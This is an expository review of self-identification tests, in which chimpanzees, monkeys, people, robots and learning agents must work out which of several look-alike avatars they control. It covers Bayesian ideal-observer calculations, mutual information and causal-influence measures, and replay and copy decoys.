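# Self-identification tests for learning agents: several bodies, replayed movement, delay and changed controls

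## What the tests ask and how they are built

In a self-identification test, a learner is shown several bodies and can steer only one of them. The test measures whether the learner finds out which one it steers, and how fast. Psychologists have run such tests on chimpanzees, monkeys and people, with cursors or coloured discs as the bodies. Computer scientists run them on artificial agents, in simple video games and in simulated rooms.

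In a small version of the test, four identical grey squares stand on a grid. The player has keys for up, down, left and right, which control one of the squares, but she isn't told which. The other three move in random directions at every step. She earns a point only when her own square enters the goal cell. If she presses up and two squares go up, one goes left and one goes down, hers must be one of the two that went up. If she then presses right and only one of those two goes right, that one is hers, and she can steer it to the goal. With worse luck, both would have gone right and she would have needed another press. On the next trial the squares start in new places, and the keys may control a different one.

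The player could also be a chimpanzee or a program, and the word *agent* covers all of them. An agent is whatever receives observations (here, the picture of the grid) and chooses actions (here, key presses). Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The point earned for reaching the goal is a *reward*. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more. The quantity to maximize is usually the expected sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

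The squares are *avatars*, and the three that do not respond to the keys are *decoys*. The player's square differs from the decoys in its *contingency*, the dependence of an avatar's movement on the agent's own actions. *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2012) defines contingency awareness as the recognition that the agent controls some parts of what it will see next while the environment alone determines the others. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the game Freeway, where the player controls a chicken but not the cars moving around it. Freeway is much easier than the four squares because the chicken does not look like a car, so an agent that has played for a while can find its avatar by appearance and stop checking what responds to its actions.

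A *self-model* is information inside an agent about its own body or control, which the agent uses to predict or to choose actions. In this modest sense, a running tally of which squares on the grid have matched the keys so far would qualify, provided the agent uses it to choose its moves.

### The common form

The tests differ a lot in their graphics and much less in their structure. There are *K* avatars. A hidden index *z*, a number from 1 to *K*, fixes which of them the agent controls. A *control mapping* *f* links each action to a movement. A delay *d* may put some steps between the two. The controlled avatar then follows one rule:

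movement of avatar *z* at step *t* = *f*(action at step *t* − *d*)

The other *K* − 1 avatars follow whatever rule the experimenter chose. The agent sees all *K* movements but never *z*. If it has a memory, it also has access to its own past actions. In the trial above, *K* is 4, *d* is zero, and *f* matches the labels on the keys.

The difficulty of the problem depends on how much of this the agent knows in advance. If it knows *f* and *d*, there are four possibilities to tell apart, one per square. If the keys are unlabelled and each produces a different direction, there are 24 ways to assign keys to directions, and so 96 combinations of square and mapping. If the delay could also be anything from zero to four steps, there are 480. With labelled keys, the agent can immediately rule out a square that goes down after a press of "up". With unlabelled keys, a single press rules out no square,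 and the agent has to see whether a square makes the *same* move each time it presses the same key. In all these cases, it is possible to calculate exactly how quickly the evidence adds up. The calculation uses the *match probability*, the chance that a decoy makes, on one step, the move that the agent's action would have produced. For a square that picks among four directions at random, it is one in four.

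Most variants of the test alter one part of this structure and leave the rest alone.

| Variant | Part that changes | What happens on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Body switch | the index *z* | During the task, a different avatar starts to obey |
| Remapping | the mapping *f* | The same avatar obeys, but with swapped or inverted keys |
| Delayed feedback | the delay *d* | The avatar obeys some steps late |
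| Replay decoys | what drives the decoys | Decoys repeat movements recorded from the same agent earlier |
| Copies | what drives the decoys | A second instance of the agent's own policy steers each decoy |

If the decoys move at random, a bystander who cannot see the keyboard could often pick out the controlled square because it heads for the goal. The agent could use the same cue without ever comparing a movement with a key press. Decoys that move with a purpose remove this cue. *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach* tests people with such decoys. Participants steer a yellow circle, the "wolf", with a joystick and try to catch a blue disc, the "sheep", while similar-looking computer-controlled wolves move about the same screen. Some of those wolves may also be chasing the sheep.

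Experiments with apes fit the same scheme. Royal Society's *Chimpanzees are self-starters* (2011) describes a Kyoto University study with *K* = 2, in which two cursors crossed a screen and the chimpanzee could move one of them. According to Live Science's *Amazing! Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who*, the researchers also slightly delayed the cursor's response or tilted its direction relative to the roll of the trackball. The delay changes *d* and the tilt changes *f*.

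In a real-time game, the agent can also identify its own cursor by letting go of the joystick and watching which cursor stops. A turn-based grid prevents this if every avatar moves at every step and there is no key for staying still.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI agents, hides still more. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the games as turn-based grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells with at most five keys, an undo and a click. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that the agent is not told in advance what the objects represent, how its inputs affect them or what completes a level. The agent therefore has to find out whether it has an avatar at all before it can work out which object that is. The designers did not set out to build a self-identification test, but the games contain parts of one. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans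 Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played. In the game G50T, one player described a grey clone as following them. The clone replays movements, as the replay decoy does, but its replay is coupled to the player's successful moves, so its behaviour depends partly on what the player does now.

### From mirrors to cursors

The older way to study self-recognition is the mirror test, which Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. The experimenter marks a part of an animal's body it cannot normally see, such as the forehead, gives it a mirror, and watches whether it uses the reflection to find and touch the mark. In *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, Khvatov (2026) groups criticisms of this method into five categories. First, the test relies on vision, which is not the main sense of many species. Second, many animals cannot reach the mark. Third, an animal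 may recognise its reflection but not care about the mark, or may treat the reflection as a companion. Fourth, upright mirrors are rare in nature. Fifth, researchers have tended to treat one visual skill as a measure of self-awareness as a whole.

Tests that use cursors or avatars avoid some of these problems. Experimenters can make the candidates look identical, so the agent can only tell them apart by contingency. The agent doesn't need a face, a hand that can reach its forehead, or language, so the same design can test monkeys, undergraduates and programs. The other problems mostly remain, since a cursor test is still visual and a joystick is no more natural to a monkey than a mirror is. Unlike the mirror test, a cursor test also doesn't require the animal to connect an image to its own skin.

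The two methods can give opposite results for the same species. Rhesus monkeys consistently fail the mirror test. But University at Buffalo's *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness* (2011) reports that the psychologist Justin Couchman trained four of them, along with 40 undergraduates, to move a cursor with a joystick while a distractor cursor partly matched their movements. Each subject then had to pick the cursor it had controlled from an array that included the distractor. Both species did so more often than chance. The sample of monkeys was small, and through training they may have learned a rule for matching movements that requires little sense of self. Still, the result suggests that the mirror test doesn't capture every form of self-awareness. Khvatov would interpret the two findings separately, because a mirror test bears on how an animal represents its own appearance and a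 cursor test on whether it can tell which events its own actions produce. Failure at one would not count against the other.

Some researchers still use mirrors and now combine them with look-alikes. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) has vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, control a body in a simulated room. The model sees through the body's eyes but cannot see the body's colour directly, so it has to learn the colour from a mirror and then walk to the matching cube. In one condition, between one and six other agents share the room, some with similar or identical colours, and the model is supposed to work out which reflection follows its own actions. The scoring can miss mistakes, because a model that takes a same-coloured agent for itself still walks to the right cube. A test with four identical squares and a goal that rewards only one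 of them avoids this problem.

### Control, representation and a wider self

People who discuss these tests often treat three separate questions as one. Does the agent control the right body, meaning that it gets that body to the goal? Does it represent which body that is? Does it have any wider notion of itself?

An agent can easily learn to control a square without representing which square it controls. Suppose the goal is always in the bottom-left corner of the grid and walls stop the squares at the edges. A policy that alternates between left and down for long enough will bring the controlled square to the goal, whichever of the four it is. The policy scores perfectly, yet nothing inside it differs between trials with different controlled squares. Moving the goal to the middle of the grid does not fully solve the problem, because the agent can push its square into a corner and then count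 steps outward, still without having distinguished it from the others. Such a policy can be detected by the moves it wastes. This is one reason to record how fast an agent succeeds as well as whether it does, and, when something changes partway through a task, to record its *adaptation time*, the number of steps it needs to regain its earlier performance.

Experimenters can also test representation more directly by having the subject point out its body after it has finished steering, as Couchman did. A program that writes text can name its body instead, but it may not act on what it names. In one condition, Ziliotto and colleagues gave the models a false written statement about their colour while the mirror showed the true one. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the true colour at some point in 95 percent of its runs but chose the right cube in 33 percent. The first figure is somewhat generous, since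 a model that named several colours in turn would also get credit. Still, information that an agent can state but does not use to steer is not enough for a self-model as defined above. Khvatov similarly attributes self-representation to an animal only where some fact about its own body or agency works as a variable in the control of its behaviour, and he wants experiments to rule out plain associative learning first.

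Researchers use terms more loosely when they discuss the wider notion of self. Choi and colleagues describe animals that keep track of where they are as "self-aware of their location", which is a claim about navigation. Couchman went further in the Buffalo account, arguing that if monkeys recognise themselves as the cause of certain actions, they probably also understand that they are separate from their environment. This is a conjecture that picking the right cursor from an array does not test. Ziliotto and colleagues are more careful and say they study a functional ability, leaving aside self-awareness in the philosophical sense.

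Two distinctions from psychology help to classify the tests. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) separates the sense of agency, of being the one who causes an action, from the sense of ownership, of being the one who undergoes an experience. A cursor test concerns agency, since a player can be sure that she is moving the grey square without feeling that it is part of her. *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Robots* (2025) applies to machines the five levels of self-awareness that the developmental psychologist Philippe Rochat distinguished in early childhood. From lowest to highest, they are telling self-made events apart from external ones, locating oneself in relation to the surroundings, recognising one's mirror image, understanding that one persists over time, and seeing oneself as others do. Finding the square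 one controls belongs to the lowest level, and an agent can do it perfectly even if its memory is erased after each trial.

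## How an agent can work out which body it controls

An *ideal observer* is a calculation that draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence. It shows how few key presses could be enough to identify the controlled body. Experimenters can also compare monkeys and neural networks with it, though they don't expect either to carry out the calculation. For the four grey squares, it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

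### The ideal observer

The calculation starts from a *prior*, the probability, before the player has pressed anything, that a given square is the one she controls. With no clues, this is 1/4 for each square.

The player next needs the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed moves if a particular square were hers. We assume for now that the keys have labels and always work, and that the decoys pick among the four directions at random. Suppose she presses "up". If square 1 is hers, it must go up, and each of the other three squares had a 1/4 chance of making the move it made. The likelihood for square 1 is therefore 1 × (1/4)³, or 1/64, if it went up, and zero if it went anywhere else.

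Bayes' rule then combines the two:

P(square *k* is hers, given the moves) = prior of *k* × likelihood under *k* ÷ the sum of that product over all four squares

The result becomes the prior for the next press. In this simple game, the rule reduces to elimination. Squares that have matched every press are equally likely to be the player's, and the rest have probability zero. If *m* decoys remain, the player's own square has probability 1/(1 + *m*).

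How fast does this go? Suppose first that the player watches a single square and it matches her *n* times in a row. Her own square would do this with certainty and a decoy with probability (1/4)ⁿ. Before the first press, there were three chances in four that she was watching a decoy, so the probability that the square is hers is now

1 / (1 + 3(1/4)ⁿ)

This gives a probability of about 57 percent after one match, 84 after two, 95.5 after three and 99 after four. Watching all four squares is better, because a mismatch in another square is also evidence. The probability then depends on how many decoys remain, and the table gives the average. The player needs an average of 1.8 presses to eliminate all three decoys.

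| Presses | One square watched, matching every time | All four watched (average) | All four watched, one press in five fails (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.1% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 91.0% | 72.3% |
| 3 | 95.5% | 97.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 89.8% |

For *K* avatars and a match probability *q*, the formula for a single watched square becomes 1/(1 + (*K* − 1)*q*ⁿ). The match probability affects the result much more than the number of avatars does. With a hundred squares instead of four, the player needs only two or three more matches to be equally confident. If decoys matched nine times in ten, she would need 39 matches in a row to pass 95 percent, instead of three. Recordings and copies of the agent make hard decoys because they can raise *q*.

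The last column of the table shows the results when one key press in five fails and the player's square moves in a random direction. Her square matches the key 85 percent of the time (the 80 percent of presses that work, plus a quarter of the remaining 20) and makes each of the other three moves 5 percent of the time. A match multiplies the odds that a square is hers by 0.85/0.25 = 3.4, compared with 4 for perfect keys. A mismatch multiplies them by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, compared with 0 for perfect keys. Most of the slowdown comes from mismatches, because they no longer eliminate a square. The observer also has to know that the keys can fail. If it assumed perfect keys, it would permanently discard the right square at the first mismatch.

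### Choosing what to press

When decoys move in all directions equally often, every key is equally informative, so a bystander with a list of the presses could identify the controlled body exactly as well as the player. Choosing which key to press helps only when some presses are more informative than others.

Suppose the goal is on the right and each decoy drifts towards it, going right with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. If the player presses "right", about two of the three decoys will go right too, and the probability she assigns to her own square will rise from 25 percent to an average of 35 percent. If she presses "left", it will rise to an average of 86 percent. She should therefore press a key that the decoys are least likely to match.

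The general version of this rule uses *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 2 bits when four squares are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. For each key, the agent works out which movements might follow, how its beliefs would change after each, and how much its entropy would fall on average. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, call this average the *expected information gain*, and the traditional adaptive method picks the test with the highest value at every step. In the example, the expected information gain is 1.7 bits for "left" and 0.4 bits for "right".

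The best key to press also depends on what the agent wants to find out. Suppose the keys have no labels, so the first press rules out no square. The agent can then repeat that key or try a new one. If it repeats the key, the agent's square must repeat its move, which a random decoy does only a quarter of the time. If it tries a new key, the agent's square must make a different move, which a decoy does three quarters of the time. Repeating the key therefore gives more information about which square is the agent's, 1.3 bits against 0.3. But a new key gives more information about the square and the key assignments together, 1.9 bits against 1.3. Rainforth and colleagues' method allows for this distinction by letting the experimenter include unknowns in the model without rewarding information about them.

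These numbers all depend on the agent's model of the decoys. If it believed the decoys were equally likely to move in any direction, it would rate "left" and "right" the same and couldn't tell which was the better test. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and advise that a rule of thumb can work better when an accurate model is unavailable.

### When to stop testing

Testing takes time, so at some point the agent should stop and decide which square it controls. In *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2013) minimize the expected number of tests plus a penalty *L* times the probability of a wrong final answer.

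Suppose a player has narrowed the choice to two squares, each with a 50 percent chance of being the one she controls. If she answers now, she is wrong half the time, so her expected loss is *L*/2, where *L* is the loss from a mistake, measured in presses. If she keeps pressing until one square is ruled out, she needs 4/3 presses on average and is never wrong. She should therefore continue if *L* is more than about 2.7 presses.

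For harder cases, Naghshvar and Javidi discuss the statistician Herman Chernoff's rule, which is to find the hypothesis that currently looks most likely and then choose the test that best separates it from all the others. As *L* grows, the cost of this rule gets relatively close to the best achievable. The rule is weak early on, when the leading hypothesis may be little more than a guess. Naghshvar and Javidi therefore start with tests that can tell every pair of hypotheses apart, and switch to Chernoff's rule once the probability of one hypothesis passes a set threshold.

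Some tests, such as the array of cursors Couchman showed his monkeys, require a single final answer. In Ziliotto and colleagues' test, the model also has to choose when to stop exploring a cluttered mirrored room. The grid game requires no final answer. A player who steers the wrong square will notice within a few presses and lose only those moves, so *L* is small and she can start towards the goal early.

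The tests also differ in how many moves they add. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) covers a version of the problem in which each action has its own cost and the agent minimizes the total while keeping its error rate below a set limit. On the grid, a press away from the goal adds two moves, one out and one back, while a press towards it adds none. If all four squares are to the left of the goal, "right" is the correct press whichever square the player controls. She can move towards the goal, collecting evidence on the way, and run a separate test only when the remaining candidates require different keys.

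*Embodiment-aware control by inference over the operator* (2026) simulates a controller that infers which of five types of human operator is using it and adjusts its control mapping accordingly. After 30 seconds, its best guess was right for 74 percent of operators, but it had settled on a suitable mapping for 89 percent, because most of its wrong guesses confused types that need the same mapping. Adding a separate term to make the controller seek information had no measurable benefit. This is only an analogy, since the controller identifies a person rather than a body, but it suggests that an agent can often choose a suitable action before it is sure what it is dealing with.

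### When a decoy only seems to obey

The calculation so far has assumed that decoys move independently of the keys. It can go badly wrong if some outside event affects both.

Suppose a light flashes at one of the four edges of the grid before every step. The player presses towards the light nine times in ten, and one decoy moves towards it every time. The decoy therefore matches her presses 90 percent of the time, although the keys have no effect on it. Her own square, with keys that fail one time in five, matches only 85 percent of the time. Over 200 steps, the decoy will have about 180 matches and her own square about 170. An observer that assumes the decoys move at random multiplies the odds in favour of one square over another by 17 for each extra match. It will typically become almost certain of the wrong square, and more steps of the same kind will make this worse.

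The player can fix this by letting a die choose the key. The decoy still follows the light, but the presses no longer do, so the decoy's match rate falls to 25 percent while her own square's stays at 85 percent. Statisticians write P(movement | action) for the probability of a movement when the agent acts as it usually does, and P(movement | do(action)) for its probability when something unrelated to the rest of the situation sets the action. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) note in *Quantifying causal influences* that the two agree only when the dependence comes from a direct influence, with no common cause, such as the light, behind both quantities.

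She could also keep her habit and compare only presses made under the same light. This works because she breaks the habit one time in ten. If she always followed the light, she would have nothing to compare, because knowing which key she pressed would add nothing to knowing the light. Janzing and colleagues also describe this limiting case. When a cause is an exact copy of a background condition, holding that condition fixed hides the cause's influence, however strong it is.

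A second reason why acting beats watching is that an agent that sets its own actions can choose them independently of everything else that is happening. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) use this idea to define control in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent controls an object in a given situation if the object's next state depends on the action when the agent sets that action deliberately and every action has some chance of occurring. They prove that testing one policy of this kind is enough, because the dependence appears under either all such policies or none.

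Under this definition, control depends on the situation. A robot arm can only move a block within its reach, and a square stuck in a corner won't respond to two of the four keys. An agent that tests its body in positions like these may underestimate its control. The definition also doesn't identify which action caused which effect. If the arm is next to the block and moves away from it, the agent still counts as controlling the block, because a different action would have moved the block.

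### Mutual information

Seitzer and colleagues measure control with *mutual information*, a standard measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. For actions *A* and the movements *M* of one avatar, it is

I(*A*; *M*) = Σ P(*a*, *m*) log₂ [P(*a*, *m*) / (P(*a*) P(*m*))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of an action *a* and a movement *m*. This equals H(*M*) − H(*M* | *A*), the entropy of the movements minus the entropy that remains once the action is known. In words, it is the number of bits that the key press reveals about the move. If the player presses keys at random, her own square scores 2 bits with perfect keys and 1.15 bits when one press in five fails. A random decoy scores 0.

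An agent can use this measure without knowing the control mapping. If someone swaps "up" and "down" on the keyboard, the square the agent controls still scores 2 bits, because the key still determines the move. The agent can therefore find its body before learning to steer it.

This requires extra presses. Suppose she has pressed each of the four keys once. Every square has made one move per key, so within this small sample she could predict every square's move perfectly from the key. Her own square scores 2 bits, but a random decoy scores 1.3 bits on average, although its true value is zero. She has to repeat the keys many times before the decoys' scores shrink towards zero.

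Mutual information has the same problem with the light. While the player follows her habit, the light-following decoy scores 1.37 bits and her own square scores 1.15. The remedy is again to calculate the score from actions that the agent sets independently. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) describes such a measure, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani's "information flow". It replaces the observed probabilities with probabilities under intervention, which removes the contribution of common causes.

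The measure can also miss real influence. Suppose a game has only two keys, "left" and "right", and a hidden switch reverses them at random on half of the steps. Whichever key the player presses, her square goes left half the time, so the mutual information is zero even though the key determines the move at every step. She could detect the influence if she could see the switch. Janzing and colleagues use this structure, called exclusive-or, to show how averaging over a third variable hides an influence.

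The score also depends on how the agent behaves. A player who only presses "up" gets zero for every square, including her own. Janzing and colleagues distinguish this actual influence from potential influence, the highest score that any way of choosing actions could produce. For a single step, Seitzer and colleagues identify that maximum with *empowerment*, which some researchers use to reward agents for reaching situations where they have many effective options. They calculate their own score as if the agent chose its actions uniformly at random. On a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up and moves an object, their method scored 0.97 at separating moments of influence from other moments, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A rule based on physical contact scored 0.79. The comparison is slightly uncertain, because for this task they had to estimate the correct answers from how far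 the arm could move in one step. *From Kicking to Causality* (Xu and Triesch, 2025) describes a later measure, the Causal Action Influence Score, which similarly compares the outcomes of a given action with outcomes overall.

### Robots that found their own arms

Roboticists used these ideas well before anyone ran multi-avatar tests on modern learning agents. In *What Can I Control?*, Kemp and Edsinger (2006) had a humanoid robot called Domo move its arm while a person waved at it and showed it objects. Their software grouped the moving patches in the camera image by colour, then calculated the mutual information between each group's position and the arm's pose. After less than two minutes of data, the highest-scoring group consisted mainly of images of the robot's hand. Kemp and Edsinger tested this on only two data sets, but the person was a real distractor and accounted for more of the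 selected patches than the robot did.

In *Morphology-Agnostic Visual Robotic Control*, Yang, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) cut the time to about 20 seconds. Their system sent a cheap robot arm roughly 100 small random commands and scored every point it could track in the image by the mutual information between the commands and the point's motion, which is zero for points that stay still. Because the commands were random, nothing in the room could have influenced both them and the motion. For comparison, Yang and colleagues also tried choosing the points that moved most. This did very poorly in nearly all settings, and noisy tracking often misled it even with no moving distractor in view.

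The closest predecessor of the ideal observer is Nico, a robot with a humanoid upper body and the proportions of a one-year-old. In *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, Kevin Gold and Brian Scassellati at Yale initially gave a robot the known time delay between an action and the motion it produces. The robot classified motion as its own if it occurred after that delay. This method was prone to error when a person moved at the same time as the robot, and Gold and Scassellati (2007) replaced it with a running calculation of probabilities in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*.

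The robot Nico compared three explanations for the movement of each object in view. An inanimate object appears to move only now and then, by accident or because of camera noise. The robot's own body moves mostly when its motors are running. Another person is modelled in the same way as the robot, but with "motors" whose state the robot has to infer. The priors were 0.8 for inanimate, 0.1 for self and 0.1 for other. About nine times a second, the program checked whether the object was moving and whether the robot's motors were running, then multiplied each explanation's probability by the likelihood of that observation under that explanation.

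Nico first had to learn the likelihoods, which it did by watching its own arm for four minutes, starting with every probability set to an uninformative 0.5. By the end, it had learned that its arm appeared to move 73 percent of the time when the motors were running and 11 percent when they were not, while inanimate objects moved 2 percent of the time. With these values, a single moment in which both the motors and an object are moving makes "self" more probable than "inanimate", despite prior odds of eight to one against it. The same moment favours "self" over "other" by less than two to one, because a person might well be moving too. To tell "self" from "other", the robot has to watch the object as its own arm starts and stops.

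Gold and Scassellati then put Nico in front of a mirror. It classified its reflection as "self" after one complete arm movement, and it classified Gold, who sat in front of it, as "other" almost as quickly. Both results held in all 20 repetitions. Nico used less information than the player of the grid game, because it registered only whether something moved, not in which direction. It also judged each object separately, so its arm and its reflection could both count as "self", whereas the ideal observer for the four squares assumes that exactly one is right.

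Gold and Scassellati concluded that recognising oneself in a mirror does not require social understanding, and that the mirror test may only measure how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback. They conceded that Nico had not taken the full test, because it never had to find a mark on its own body. They were also puzzled that Nico needed only four minutes, while children take nearly two years to recognise themselves and chimpanzees typically need a few days with a mirror before they stop treating the reflection as a companion. They suggested that animals learn a much richer model of how their bodies move, which takes longer to train.

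The human in these trials was fairly easy to tell apart from the robot because none of his activities imitated its timing. Gold checked his watch, drank water and juggled, while Nico swept its arm to a random position about every five seconds.

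## Decoys that move like the agent: recordings and copies

The robot Nico would have had more trouble ruling out someone who imitated its arm sweeps than it had ruling out Gold. Experimenters build the hardest decoys by replaying a recording of the agent's own movements or by running a copy of its policy. A recording cannot react to anything the agent does now, while a copy may do exactly what the agent does, at the same moment and for the same reason.

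### What a recording controls for

One player taps the keys in quick bursts and keeps to the edge of the grid, while another moves slowly through the middle. If the decoys move at random, anyone who knows a player's habits can pick out her square without seeing the keyboard. A replay decoy removes this clue because it repeats her moves from an earlier game, with the same speed, pauses and favourite routes. The only remaining difference is that her square responds to the keys she is pressing now.

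If a player presses "up" 40 percent of the time and each of the other three keys 20 percent of the time, her square and a replay decoy will both go up about 40 percent of the time over many steps. A bystander who sees only the screen can't use this to tell them apart, however long he watches. But the player knows when she pressed "up". Her own square goes up on every such press, while the decoy does so on only 40 percent of them. Each time a square goes up when she presses "up", the odds that it is hers rather than the decoy are therefore multiplied by 2.5.

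The recording has to come from a comparable situation. If the goal was in the top left corner when the experimenter made the recording and is now in the bottom right, the decoy will head for an empty corner and the bystander can rule it out. The bystander may also be able to identify the live square if the recording comes from a game with only one square. A player who is looking for her square may wiggle it back and forth, which she had no reason to do in the recorded game.

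Experimenters can check for such leaks by comparing live motion with recorded motion when nobody is in control. Salomon, Szpiro-Grinberg and Lamy (2011), in *Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing*, ran a check of this kind as an additional experiment in a study of visual search. Participants looked for a target of known shape among moving items while continuously moving a computer mouse with one hand. The mouse controlled one item, which could be the target or a distractor, and the other items followed recorded paths. Participants didn't need to work out which item they controlled, but they were more accurate when it was the target, and extra items on the screen hurt their performance less. The additional experiment confirmed that the live motion was not physically more noticeable than the recorded motion, so the benefit came from control.

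The distractor in the University at Buffalo study of monkeys partly matched the monkey's current movements, so it had some contingency, whereas a recording has none.

### Three chimpanzees and their own recordings

*The perception of self-agency in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2011), a Kyoto University study by Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga, used replay decoys to test chimpanzees for self-monitoring, a process that psychologists often assume in people. On this account, someone who makes a voluntary movement predicts its visible effect and compares the prediction with what happens. Mirror studies had shown that some animals recognise themselves, but the process behind this remained unclear.

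Three adult female chimpanzees first learned to use a trackball to move a white cursor towards green rectangular targets. In the test, the chimpanzee touched the screen to start a trial and saw two identical cursors. She controlled one with the trackball, while the other replayed movements she had made in an earlier game. The trial ended when she hit a target or ran out of time. She then touched one of the cursors, and received a piece of apple or a raisin if it was the one she had been steering.

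All three animals chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time, according to *I control therefore I am*, a report for the news agency AFP (Banguet and Hood, 2011). Live Science gives the score as 99 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The high scores do not prove that the chimpanzees compared the cursors with their own hand movements. A trial ended when the live cursor hit a target, so an animal might have learned to touch whichever cursor was on a target at the end. The second experiment addressed such shortcuts. Some trials worked as before, but in the others the trackball had no effect and both cursors were recordings. One repeated movements the chimpanzee had once made with the ball, and the other repeated the movements of a decoy. An animal that judged by control should have done well only when the trackball worked, while one that judged by how the cursors looked should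 have done equally well in both kinds of trial. *The perception of self-agency in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* concludes that simple associative responses could not explain the animals' performance, which implies that they did worse when the trackball had no effect.

Only the most successful chimpanzee took part in the third experiment, which used a delayed or tilted cursor. Both changes disrupted her choices, so she had been using the timing of the movement as well as its direction. Live Science reports that her performance dropped below the level of random guessing. An animal that had lost track of its cursor should still be right half the time, so she must have tended to choose the recording. Perhaps the recording looked more like what she was trying to do, since it moved smoothly towards a target while her own cursor veered off course. One animal's errors aren't enough to confirm this,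 but Kaneko and Tomonaga found something similar when they varied where the decoy was heading.

### Judging by the goal

In *Relative Contributions of Kinematical Information and Goal Representation* (Kaneko and Tomonaga, 2010), chimpanzees and people had to find which of two cursors they controlled and steer it to either of two targets. The chimpanzees took longer when the decoy cursor happened to be heading for the target they had chosen. People took about the same time whether or not the decoy was heading for their target.

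Kaneko and Tomonaga (2012) gave a fuller account two years later in *Relative contributions of goal representation and kinematic information to self-monitoring*. They report that chimpanzees had difficulty when the decoy moved towards the target, even if its path did not correspond to their hand movements. Suppose the target is in the middle of the screen, with the live cursor on its left and the decoy on its right. As both approach the target, the live cursor moves right and the decoy moves left. An animal can tell them apart at once by comparing the direction of its hand with the direction of each cursor, but not by checking only whether each cursor is getting closer to the target. Kaneko and Tomonaga conclude that chimpanzees rely mainly on the goal of the movement, while people combine the goal with the details of the motion. They point to a similar difference in imitation, where chimpanzees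 can reproduce the goal of someone else's action but have difficulty copying the movements.

This would also explain why a recording could be chosen over a tilted cursor. However, part of the delay in the 2010 experiment might have a simpler cause. Two cursors that start close together and head for the same target follow similar paths, so any observer has less evidence to tell them apart. This is less of a concern in the 2012 experiment because the decoy's motion did not correspond to the participant's actions. The people also didn't slow down when they faced the same decoys, although they may have been so quick at the task that a small delay didn't show.

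### How often the decoy makes the same move

For decoys that act like the agent, the match probability follows from the agent's policy. Suppose that the decoy uses the same policy in the same situation, but makes its choices independently. If the policy chooses "up" with probability *p*₁, the agent and the decoy both go up with probability *p*₁ × *p*₁. The same applies to every other action, so the probability that they make the same move, whichever it is, is

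r = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²

With four equally likely moves, *r* is 0.25, the same as for a random decoy. The chance that the decoy matches the agent on all *n* steps is *r*ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at the third step.

A trained agent usually has a clear preference among moves. If its policy chooses one move 97 percent of the time and each of the other three 1 percent of the time, *r* is 0.97² + 3 × 0.01², or about 0.94. The chance of no divergence now takes 50 steps to fall below 5 percent. With three such decoys on the screen, the chance that at least one still matches the agent takes 66 steps to fall that low. The first divergence from a single decoy comes after 17 steps on average, compared with 1.3 for the agent that chooses evenly. On a small grid, the agent would often reach the goal before then. Practice can therefore make self-identification harder, because a more consistent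 agent is more likely to repeat the moves in a recording of its past behaviour.

These figures assume that the two squares are in the same situation. If the agent's square is to the left of the goal and the decoy is to the right, the agent goes right 97 percent of the time and the decoy goes left 97 percent of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities for each move and adding the products gives a chance of about 0.02 that both squares make the same move, so the decoy will almost certainly diverge on the first step. A replay decoy is therefore difficult to tell from the agent's square only when its recorded moves suit the agent's present position, and experimenters who want a hard test have to choose such recordings.

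The agent can also make the test easier by pressing a key that the decoy is unlikely to match, as in the earlier example of decoys that drift towards the goal. If it presses a key it uses only 1 percent of the time, a recording of its usual behaviour has only a 1 percent chance of making the same move. It would need about 150 presses of its favourite key to get equally strong evidence. This works even if the agent always chooses the same action in the same situation and the experimenter replays a trial with an identical layout. The recording then matches every habitual move, but one unusual press is enough to show that it is a decoy.

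### Copies that receive the same information

Pressing an unusual key to expose a decoy can fail when the decoy is a copy of the agent. The copy runs the same policy, so if that policy includes a plan for exposing decoys, both may press the unusual key at the same time.

Suppose two instances of one deterministic policy, A and B, each steer one of two squares on a grid, and neither is told which square it controls. Both receive the same picture of the whole grid and have no history yet, so both press the same key, say "up", and both squares go up. The instances now have the same new picture and the same history, so they choose the same key again, and this repeats for as long as the game goes on. Even if one square starts near the top and the other near the bottom, they will move in formation, because A and B still receive the same picture.

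Neither instance can learn from these movements which square it steers. Both have the same information, so they must give the same answer. If both answer "square 1", one is right and the other is wrong, so their average score is 50 percent. For *K* instances in the same position, the average is 1 in *K*, the same as guessing.

Unreliable keys do not help the instances tell which square is theirs, although they may appear to. Suppose both instances press "up", square 1 goes up and square 2 slips to the left. If the keys fail as often as in the earlier example, an instance that treats the other square as a random decoy will favour square 1 by 17 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. Both instances will reach this conclusion, so one of them will be wrong. An instance that knew its copy controlled the other square would stay at 50 percent, because it would expect both squares to have received the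 same command, and either one could have slipped.

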